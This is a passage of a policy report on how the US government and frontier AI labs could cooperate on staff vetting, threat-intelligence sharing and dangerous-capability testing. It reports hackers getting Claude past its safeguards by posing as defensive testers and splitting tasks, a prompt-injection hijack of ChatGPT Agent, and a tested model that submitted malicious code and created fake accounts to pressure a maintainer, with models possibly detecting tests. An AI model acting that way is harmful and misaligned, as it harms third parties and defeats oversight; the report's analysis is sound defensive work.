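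Continuous vetting follows the decision and has largely replaced reinvestigation every five years or so. Automated searches look for new events such as arrests and alert the agency. The system covers about 984,000 people in industry. Continuous vetting would have suited the Ding case better than any check at hiring, provided somebody acted on the alerts in time. The queue of alerts needing further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, and contractors complain that they get no reliable date for a resolution.

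The American clearance system fits frontier labs badly for two reasons. First, only American citizens can hold a full clearance, with rare and limited exceptions. Britain has no general citizenship requirement for its main vetting level and instead asks for several years' residence, which gives investigators a record to examine. Second, an American clearance exists to protect classified information, and commercial model weights are not classified, so an engineer who can copy a lab's best model but never sees classified information has no grounds for a clearance.

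### What the government has offered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the intelligence chief and the NSA to build partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, by early October. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting staff, so agencies don't have to offer it and labs don't have to accept it. The memorandum creates no new rights, and an invitation to volunteer probably does not count as the kind of security requirement that would exempt a lab from Title VII. In December the NSA said it was working with the labs but did not mention vetting.

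Congress has come no closer to a vetting law. Gekker and colleagues pointed to Section 1627, proposed for the fiscal 2026 defence bill, as an example of legislation that could set rules on insider threats at AI companies. Congress passed a section with the same title, renumbered 1513, in December 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to impose it on the contractors who develop or host that AI. The section mentions insider threats only among the Pentagon's own workforce and does not mention vetting lab employees. It could still affect them indirectly, because the framework's strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, and the Pentagon might decide that this requires vetted staff. The Pentagon must weigh any such requirement against how much it would slow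 AI development.

The strongest proposal so far concerns a single research field, breaking codes with AI. Citing Reuters, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the NSA was considering requiring clearances for sensitive work in this field, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such work at its request. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules. If they do, the government would require clearances for ideas that began in a private company and that no agency had classified.

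### Three designs for a lab of 2,000

Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees. Twenty security staff and executives would act on a classified warning. Sixty engineers can access the raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards. Another 500 researchers use unreleased models or know the main training methods, and the remaining 1,420 do other work. A quarter of the people in each group are new every year, and 40 percent of the engineers and researchers are not American citizens.

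That last number is a guess, because the labs do not publish the actual number. The nearest figure comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Some of them were always citizens, and many others have become citizens.

The lab could seek clearances for only the 20 people who need the government's warnings. It could ask the government to run a tailored check for foreign intelligence links on the 560 engineers and researchers, without granting them clearances. Or it could require all 560 to hold a Top Secret clearance. The table assumes a tailored check takes 45 days, the government's target for most preliminary decisions on high-risk jobs.

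| | Clear the 20 | Tailored check on 560 | Clear all 560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff whom the citizenship rule shuts out | None, if the lab picks citizens | None | 224 |
| New hires' waiting time, added up over a year | 3 person-years | 17 person-years | 93 person-years |
| Can receive classified warnings | Yes | No | Yes, where the job requires it |
| Effect on insider risk | Very small | Moderate | Largest, among those who remain |
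| Legal basis | Exists, with a sponsor | Statute or contract for anything compulsory | New law, or classified weights |

Clearing the 20 would be a small burden, but it would do almost nothing to protect against a spy among the engineers. Clearing all 560 would shut out two-fifths of the people who build the models, and the lab could not replace them quickly. Each year, new hires would together spend 93 person-years waiting for clearance, about a sixth of the group's working time, though they could do less sensitive work meanwhile.

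Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, argues that excluding people by nationality is self-defeating because it pushes talent elsewhere and speeds up China's own research. The claim about talent is hard to dispute. About 38 percent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, according to a count cited by Just Security, and Beijing recruits abroad through state programmes. An engineer barred from a San Francisco lab can take what they learned there to another employer.

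A tailored check avoids most of that loss, and the nuclear power industry already uses one. Federal rules require reactor operators to check the identity, job history, credit and criminal record of anyone who will enter sensitive areas unescorted, and to arrange a psychological assessment. Congress gave operators access to FBI fingerprint records for these checks. Workers don't need a security clearance, and foreigners can qualify. An AI version would add a search of the government's counterintelligence files. The lab would receive only a recommendation, which would keep the sources secret and make California's disclosure law less of a problem. A statute would still be cleaner, because it could specify which state rules it overrides and for which jobs.

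Just Security proposes stricter checks for people with more access. In the invented lab, the 1,420 would have their immigration status checked and their names compared with government watchlists. The 500 researchers would answer questions about regular travel to certain countries, contacts with their officials and business ties there. The 60 engineers would go through something close to a clearance investigation, followed by continuous monitoring. This seems the best arrangement for now, alongside clearances for the 20. If the lab moved to SL5, the case for clearing the 60 as well would be much stronger, and the government would need to make an exception for the 24 or so who are not citizens.

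Even a good check will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose two of the 560 work for a foreign intelligence service, and the check flags half of all spies and 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag one spy and about 28 loyal employees. If a flag ended a career, the lab would lose all 28 and still have a spy on staff. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look, and perhaps to a temporary change of access.

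The 28 would also not be a random sample, because a check that looks for relatives and contacts abroad will pick out immigrants, particularly those from China, even if no one intended that. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese descent. Judging conduct and contacts instead of birthplace makes a check fairer, and more useful because it catches the American citizen with gambling debts, but it doesn't remove the problem. The lab or the agency should publish how many people it flags by national origin and how many it later clears, so that outsiders can see whether the burden is disproportionate.

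Vetting also gives the state power over individual employees. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election. He also ordered agencies to suspend clearances held at Krebs's employer, the security company SentinelOne. Courts rarely overturn clearance decisions because, since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, they have treated them as a matter for the executive. If everyone with access to the weights needed a clearance, an administration could remove a lab's chief scientist, or threaten to, without proving anything in public.

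A lab can resist a government recommendation more easily than a revocation, but a lab that depends on government contracts will rarely overrule one. The employee therefore needs a way to challenge the recommendation before someone outside the agency that made it, such as a cleared judge who can read the secret evidence. The law should also bar the government from using employees' answers on the vetting form for any other purpose, including immigration enforcement. Otherwise, the foreign researchers whose contacts matter most will have a strong reason not to list them.

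## Sharing threat intelligence in both directions

Clearing twenty of a lab's staff to read classified warnings is worthwhile only if the warnings arrive in time and are understandable. The government has tried to share such warnings with older industries since the 1990s, and its auditors were already listing the obstacles in 2004. Frontier labs are a new case because they also hold intelligence that the state wants. Foreign hackers now use American AI models in their attacks, and often only the company running the model can see this.

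### How a warning travels

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages in which a foreign hacking team discusses breaking into a frontier lab through one of its suppliers. The lab would want the supplier's name and some indicators, which are technical traces its computers can search for automatically, such as an internet address or the fingerprint of a malicious program.

An analyst at the NSA first has to notice that the messages matter to the lab. That is hard if they mention only the supplier, because the analyst won't know who supplies the lab unless the lab has told the agency. Labs could improve the warnings they get by giving the agency a list of the companies and software they depend on.

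The analyst then classifies the report, because its wording could reveal which messages the NSA can read. Before anyone without a clearance can see it, an official has to rewrite it as sanitised intelligence, which leaves out how the agency learned the facts. The agency that collected the intelligence must approve the new version, and it has reason to be cautious, because everyone involved will know who approved a careless sentence that exposes a source, but a lab that isn't warned usually never learns that a warning existed.

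Sanitising can also remove what made the warning useful. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) collects reviews by seven inspectors general of how agencies shared cyber threat information in 2023 and 2024. The Treasury complained that other agencies' information was typically classified and often lacked any context once declassified. A security team can't tell from a bare internet address whether to block it, watch it or ignore it because the attackers abandoned it months ago.

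Government threat intelligence often arrives late. One Treasury office received information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active. An organisation interviewed for GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) said the FBI briefed it about five months after identifying the threat. By then a thief could have copied a model's weights many times.

A lab that receives the classified version may still be unable to use it. The Commerce and Justice departments had no way to move indicators from classified sources onto their unclassified systems. A lab's monitoring software also runs on unclassified machines, so a cleared security officer could read a malicious address on a classified system but have no permitted way to search the lab's network for it.

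Finally, the lab should tell the agency whether the warning helped, so that the agency can learn what to send next. Agencies get little of this feedback. The DHS Office of Inspector General asked 135 participants in CISA's automated sharing system what they thought of it for its report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). Ten replied, all private organisations.

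CISA stopped using classified indicators to protect networks in December 2023. It shut down two services that checked traffic against them, one for federal agencies and one that reached private companies through approved providers, because it had decided that the indicators cost more in technology and staff than their likely successes justified, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General. Those services protected many networks against many attackers, so CISA's conclusion may not apply to a few labs that a top state has singled out. Still, it suggests that a lab should ask the government for explanations and early warnings before it asks for classified indicators such as network addresses.

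### The channels that exist

Most infrastructure sectors have at least one ISAC, a member-run centre where companies pool threat information. According to GAO, ISACs also sanitise reports before passing them on, so a bank can warn its rivals about an attack without revealing that it was the victim. Some receive federal money, but many charge for membership.

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to plan defences with large technology and security companies instead of only sending them alerts. The collaborative ran two exercises in 2024 that simulated attacks on AI systems, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the contributors. The playbook is voluntary, and CISA has lost many of its staff since publishing it.

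The NSA opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020 for defence contractors. Its free services include a filter that stops a company's computers from connecting to known malicious sites. The NSA can use what it knows to protect companies this way without telling them why a site is on the list. A lab with a Pentagon contract can use the center, which includes the NSA's AI Security Center.

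The electricity industry has the most ambitious scheme, the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, whose members serve roughly three-quarters of American electricity customers. A device at the edge of each participating utility's network collects traffic data. Analysts at a Department of Energy laboratory compare the data with government intelligence, some of it classified, and send back alerts that the utility can act on. The classified material stays with people who are cleared to hold it.

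| Channel | Run by | What passes through it | Fit for a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACs | Member companies | Sanitised reports and alerts | Good for common criminals, weaker for spies |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | CISA | Joint plans, alerts, incident details | Labs already take part, but CISA is short of staff |
| Cybersecurity Collaboration Center | NSA | Protective services and threat briefings | Open to labs with defence contracts |
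| Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program | Electricity ISAC and the Department of Energy | Traffic data one way, alerts the other | The best model for checking a lab's network against secrets |
| Automated Indicator Sharing | CISA | Unclassified indicators, machine to machine | Cheap, but short on context |

An AI version of the electricity scheme would need limits. A government sensor monitoring a lab's whole network would also collect customer data, and few labs would accept that. The sensor could instead monitor only the research network, where the weights and unreleased models are kept and outside traffic should be rare.

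Banks have a useful arrangement that AI labs lack. The Treasury has its own intelligence office, and a separate Treasury team rewrites intelligence for the financial sector at an unclassified level. Because the team is part of the Treasury, its members know how banks work. The equivalent department for AI would be Commerce, which houses CAISI, but Commerce shared no threat indicators with private companies in 2023 or 2024 and authorised no clearances for that purpose.

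### What auditors and economists found

The best numbers are for Automated Indicator Sharing, which CISA built in 2016 to pass unclassified threat indicators between computers in real time. The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General.

| Year | Indicators shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
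| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The number of indicators shared fell by 93 percent from 2020 to 2022, mostly because one federal agency stopped contributing. It had been sharing about nine million indicators and cited what The Record describes as unspecified security concerns. The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one participant, a cybersecurity company that joined that March and added more than four million indicators to each of two collections, or over eight million of the year's 10.3 million.

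Totals like these don't measure how much protection the system provides. Ten million addresses without context may be less useful than one accurate phone call, and the Department of Energy reported that companies were tired of receiving so many. The ten participants who answered the investigators found the system useful, but those who had lost interest in it were presumably less likely to reply. The system costs about $1 million a month.

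GAO's 2023 study was broader, examining how 14 federal agencies share cyber threat information with infrastructure companies. GAO reviewed documents and interviewed officials from those agencies and seven outside bodies. Six barriers, including limits on sharing classified information, were each named by at least a third of the 21 organizations. Thirteen agencies had started to address the barriers, but all 14 acknowledged that the problems remained. The agencies used 11 methods of sharing, and GAO asked CISA to assess whether that mix made sense. By September 2025, CISA had sent GAO agendas and notes from its monthly classified briefings, but no overall comparison of the methods.

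These studies record what officials and a few companies thought. The inspectors general judged that agencies generally shared information on time, though they also listed delays of weeks. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that the law behind the system had helped sharing. That is plausible, but none of the studies measured whether sharing prevented break-ins, so they can't show how much safer it made anyone.

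Economists have studied why competitors withhold security information from each other. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed that companies that share can reach the same level of security for less money. But each is tempted to use the others' information and contribute nothing, so sharing breaks down without some outside incentive. Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose, in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), were more hopeful. In their model, sharing and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is more valuable in industries where customers can easily switch between suppliers, as they can between chatbots.

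In a hypothetical example, four labs each have one warning to share every quarter. Sharing costs a lab $2 million in staff time and embarrassment and is worth $1 million to each of the other three. If all four shared, they would gain a net $4 million a quarter in total, but any one lab would do better by staying silent and still getting $3 million in value from the others' warnings.

The labs meet every quarter, however, so the other three can cut off a lab that they catch holding back. Suppose a lab values next quarter's money at 90 percent of this quarter's. Sharing for ever is then worth $1 million / (1 − 0.9) = $10 million to it. If the others catch a silent lab with probability *p* each quarter, staying silent is worth

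$3 million / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − *p*))

At *p* = 0.1 that comes to almost $16 million, so the lab does not share. It gains from sharing only if *p* is above about 0.22.

In practice, labs can rarely tell when a rival has suffered an attack and said nothing. The government sometimes can, because it may see the stolen files in the attacker's possession. Legally required incident reports would also expose a lab that stayed silent. By making silence riskier, the state can help labs share with one another even when it adds no intelligence of its own.

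### A law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows American companies to share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the government and one another, despite other laws that might forbid it. According to Inside Privacy, the Act also limits their liability for sharing, exempts what they share from public records requests and preserves legal privilege. The American Public Power Association adds that it gives them antitrust protection. Companies must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat.

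Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and let it lapse on 30 September 2025. The bill that ended a government shutdown revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. The White House wanted ten more years, but some members of Congress resisted, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). In February, a spending law renewed the Act until the end of September and covered the gap retroactively (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). Another stopgap then extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

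*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035 and hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, is the obstacle there. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision on speech. Retroactive renewal has so far spared companies the worst effects of a lapse, but a lawyer advising a lab during one can't count on it.

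Even when it is in force, the Act fits AI poorly. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may harm the security of an information system. Stealing model weights clearly qualifies, and so does using a model to hack a bank. Asking a model for help with a pathogen does not, because the target is people rather than computers. A lab that wanted to warn the government about such a customer, or warn a rival lab the customer might turn to next, would have to rely on other laws. The main federal law on stored messages lets a service disclose them in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but that exception may not cover a suspicious pattern that builds up over months.

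### What Anthropic saw in September 2025

The best-documented warning from a lab to the state concerns a hacking campaign that used Claude. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The hackers chose about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and told the model it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security company. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

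Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. A handful of the break-ins succeeded. Claude's reports also included passwords that didn't work and public information labeled as secret, so the hackers had to check its results.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities, then published a report on 13 November. The investigation ended days before the 2015 Act lapsed. If the company had spotted the hackers a few weeks later, its lawyers would have had to reassess what it could tell the victims.

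A warning from the government might have shortened the campaign. At a House hearing on 17 December, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said the hackers had used a network that hid their country of origin. IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports that the company's software would have flagged the users earlier if it had recognised that they were in China. Intelligence agencies track networks of this kind. A sanitised list of the addresses in use during the campaign could have given Anthropic the information it lacked, although nobody has shown that an agency had such a list.

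Graham asked Congress for a programme through which developers could report threats to the relevant agencies, and told lawmakers that companies needed "good and quick and sensitive channels", Axios reported. Graham also wanted companies to be able to warn one another. Such warnings matter because hackers who lose their accounts at one lab can open new ones at another the same day.

Publishing is a poor substitute for such channels. According to CyberScoop, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic's account contained no indicators, so outsiders had little way to check it. Without them, other defenders also could not search their own records for the same intruders. Anthropic did share information privately with victims and industry partners, and publishing indicators such as the hackers' addresses would have revealed which parts of their network it had found.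 A trusted private channel could have given the details to people who could use them, while the public account explained the method.

The public reports have grown since then. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers 37 separately labelled groups. These reports are still voluntary, and each shows only what one company chose to look for and disclose. The state therefore can't tell whether a lab that reports little has few hostile customers or weak monitoring.

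### The advisory on distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a rival copy some abilities without stealing weights. Developers also use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models.

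On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A public advisory like this is the most fully sanitised form of intelligence the state can share, since anyone can read it. It gives smaller developers a reason to look for the same behaviour and supports labs that want to refuse certain customers.

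Sources disagree about how much the copying matters. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July.

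Labs also have a commercial interest in reporting distillation that they lack when they report a hacker, because they face less competition if the government names and restricts a foreign rival. Officials should therefore check labs' evidence of distillation more sceptically than their reports of break-ins. The 2015 Act may not protect labs that share this evidence, because its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms. A campaign that uses fraudulent accounts may fall outside that exclusion, but a lab would want to know before sending a rival the details.

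### Competitors who talk to one another

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities in frontier models. The arrangement is the closest thing the labs have to their own ISAC. The members know the technology and can warn each other without government legal review. But the forum has no secret intelligence to contribute, and it has no power over members that withhold information or labs that haven't joined.

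Some companies fear that sharing like this could break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to limit competition. The Justice Department told the inspectors general that this fear was among the barriers to sharing. It is mostly misplaced for ordinary warnings, since the department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that antitrust law should not block legitimate cybersecurity sharing, and the 2015 Act exempts exchanges of indicators.

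Warnings about capabilities are legally riskier to share, and the 2015 Act does not cover them. If one lab tells its rivals that its next model can design dangerous viruses, it also tells them roughly how good the model is and perhaps when it will go on sale. If all the labs then delay their releases, they might be acting out of prudence or under an illegal agreement.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The allegation is unproven and doesn't concern threat sharing, but the case still gives company lawyers a reason to keep their executives out of a shared meeting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had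 asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption is hard to confine, because labs that may lawfully discuss whether a model is too dangerous to release could use those discussions to talk about its price. Guidance is quicker to write and easier to correct than an exemption.

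Its weakness is that it binds only the government. Regulators can promise not to sue, but customers brought the September case, and they can recover three times their losses if they win. Guidance is probably enough for sharing information about vulnerabilities and hostile customers, where the legal risk was already small. For talks about capabilities, a narrow statute would protect the labs better. It could list the subjects they may discuss, exclude prices and release dates, and require a government official to attend and keep a record.

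### A centre for AI threats

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security with help from CAISI and the National Cyber Director, to share AI security warnings across the infrastructure sectors. The plan aimed it more at the many organisations that use AI than at the few that build it. A year later, the department had still not met the need for a place where labs and agencies could exchange warnings, and proposals for one were still appearing. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, for example, called for a "federal fusion point for AI risk information".

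In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center, an office where people from different organisations combine what they know. Hersman formerly directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that works against weapons of mass destruction. Her argument starts from the export-control dispute that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. She writes that neither side had a standard process or a shared set of facts, so they made up the rules as they went.

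Hersman is mainly concerned about the threats that will come after cyberattacks, such as the misuse of biology. Companies see hacking every day and have at least some channels for warning one another. Attempts to misuse biology are rare, and government and industry have no established way to share information about them. Intelligence on who wants biological weapons is also highly classified. An AI company can see a customer's odd questions about a virus, but only an intelligence analyst may know whether they match the problem a foreign weapons programme is stuck on.

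Putting the lab's investigator and the analyst in one secure room would solve much of that. The analyst could suggest what to search for, the investigator could search the lab's records, and neither would have to hand over a database. Britain's NCSC already does something similar for cybersecurity, bringing in company staff part-time while their employers keep paying them. Joint searching needs both secret knowledge and the lab's data, so it belongs among the functions shared under clearance.

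Fusion centers have a discouraging history, though. After 2001 the United States supported dozens of them to combine federal and local intelligence on terrorism. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee reviewed thirteen months of their reporting and found much of it late or useless. It could not identify any terrorist plot that the reports had helped to disrupt. Those centers had many contributors and few real threats to study. An AI fusion center would have a handful of contributing labs and a steady supply of cases, at least in hacking, but it could fail in the same way if its staff judged their work by the number of reports they produced.

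A better measure would be the time between an agency collecting a piece of intelligence and a lab acting on it. The center could shorten that time only if the agencies let their staff there approve sanitised wording themselves. Otherwise each warning would go back to headquarters for approval and wait in the same queue as before.

Labs will also have to trust the center enough to report bad news. By Anthropic's account, the government's intervention in June followed the discovery of a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. A lab that expects to lose its best product for two weeks will hesitate to report the next jailbreak. Aviation dealt with a similar fear in 1976 by having pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of to the regulator. The regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Labs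 could report to the center on similar terms, as long as the protection excluded any lab that hid or lied about a serious danger.

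## Evaluating dangerous capabilities and deciding on release

When Anthropic lost two models for more than two weeks in June 2026, people argued about how dangerous the models were and who was entitled to act on the answer. A lab can run most tests for dangerous capabilities alone, but interpreting the results of a few requires secret knowledge it lacks. American law does not settle who may block a release.

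### What a lab can test without secrets

In an uplift trial, the lab gives some volunteers the model and others only the internet, asks both groups to work through a dangerous task on paper, and compares the results. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked people to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Volunteers with the model scored 63 percent on average, against 25 percent for those without it. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its danger threshold, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

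Hacking ability is easier to measure because a break-in either works or fails. Testers build practice targets with deliberate flaws, or whole simulated company networks, and record how far the model gets. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview this way. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

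Running these tests doesn't require a security clearance, but interpreting the results sometimes does. A biologist without one can tell whether the volunteers' plans fit the published science, but not whether the model is good at the one step that a real weapons programme is stuck on. A model that is good at that step would be far more dangerous than its score suggests.

| Danger | What a lab can measure alone | What it needs the state for |
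|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Success against practice targets and public software | Comparison with state hackers' secret methods |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Whether people do better with the model, on paper or in harmless laboratory work | Knowing which steps hold up real programmes |
| Nuclear weapons | Little beyond textbook physics | Knowing whether an answer about weapon design is right |
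| Breaking encryption | Progress on the underlying mathematics | Knowing which secret systems are exposed |
| Escape or sabotage by the model | Nearly everything | Little, except realistic state-grade defences to test against |

### The nuclear classifier

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out independently. A lab testing whether its model can design a nuclear weapon needs correct answers to check the model's against, and collecting them could break the law. Anthropic called nuclear risks "challenging for a private company acting alone" to evaluate, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

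The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, has the knowledge needed to judge whether an AI model reveals sensitive nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the agency was testing Claude for this. In August 2025 Anthropic and the NNSA announced a tool for spotting dangerous nuclear conversations among the many harmless ones about power stations, medicine and history.

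Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) needed each other to build the classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless. Anthropic could see its customers' conversations but didn't know which details pointed to weapons work. The NNSA did, but it had no general right to read the conversations. The NNSA therefore wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that separate weapons work from ordinary curiosity, in a form Anthropic's engineers could use, and Anthropic built the classifier from that list.

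The classifier was tested on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of real conversations, which protected users' privacy, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly and helped refine it.

Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary testing, catching 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts and wrongly flagging none of the harmless ones. These figures imply that only about 70 of the prompts were harmless, which is too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless conversations would have about a one in eight chance of making no mistakes on 70 of them. It would also raise 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

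The test was also based on the same list of indicators as the classifier, so it measured how well the classifier had learned the list, but not whether people seeking a weapon ask about things the NNSA left out. Anthropic still started using the classifier on real conversations, which was reasonable because a false alarm does little harm if it only prompts a closer look.

Despite its limits, the project is a good example of how a company can share work with the state. Government specialists turned secret knowledge into something the company could use, and the company did not hand over its customers' data. This approach may be harder to copy in biology, where legitimate research overlaps much more with weapons work, so a list of warning signs would flag many ordinary scientists.

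### Government testers need containment too

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, began as the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models for national security risks before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made agreements with it in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

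CAISI and the British institute both worked with OpenAI in 2025 on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws and combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI's instructions. About half the time, the attack could take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

This work was valuable, but it depended more on skill and independence than on secrets, and a good private company might have found the same flaws. The state's unique contribution is to run tests that use classified knowledge. These tests require the secret questions and the model to be in the same place. Sending the questions to the lab's computers exposes the secrets, so it is usually better to install the model on a classified government system. That creates another copy of the weights to guard, and the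 government must protect it at least as well as the lab protects the original.

A different weakness emerged in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

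Evaluators have good reason to switch safeguards off, because an attacker may find a way round them, but doing so makes the barrier between the test and the outside world more important. The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often described attacking as harmful when asked separately. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a model to stop when it reaches a real target, and it is much safer to test on a network that physically cannot reach one.

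Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also more often described the situation as a test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models detecting the test, and nobody can tell how much.

The incident also weakens the assumption that a dangerous model is safer in the state's hands. Government testers will often have the newest models with the fewest safeguards. These testers should follow the same containment rules as the lab. They should use a simulated internet wherever possible, have a person watch the run, and agree beforehand on who must warn an outsider if the model gets out.

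### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

The dispute over release began in April 2026, when Anthropic decided by itself not to put Mythos Preview on general sale. It announced that the model could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about fifty organisations access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool.

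Anthropic then proposed to give about seventy more organisations access to Mythos Preview, and the White House objected. Officials cited national security and doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The doubt about computing power came partly from the government's interest as a customer, so it was not a neutral judge of who else should have access. According to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), the NSA was already using the model, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk and had been trying to cut the company off since February.

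On 12 June the government went from objecting to issuing an order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter to Anthropic. The department normally controls exports by publishing a rule that lists the goods and destinations that require a licence. An "is informed" letter instead lets the department tell one company that particular transactions need a licence, without first publishing a rule or asking for comments. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of agency action.

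The licence requirement covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The requirement led the company to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

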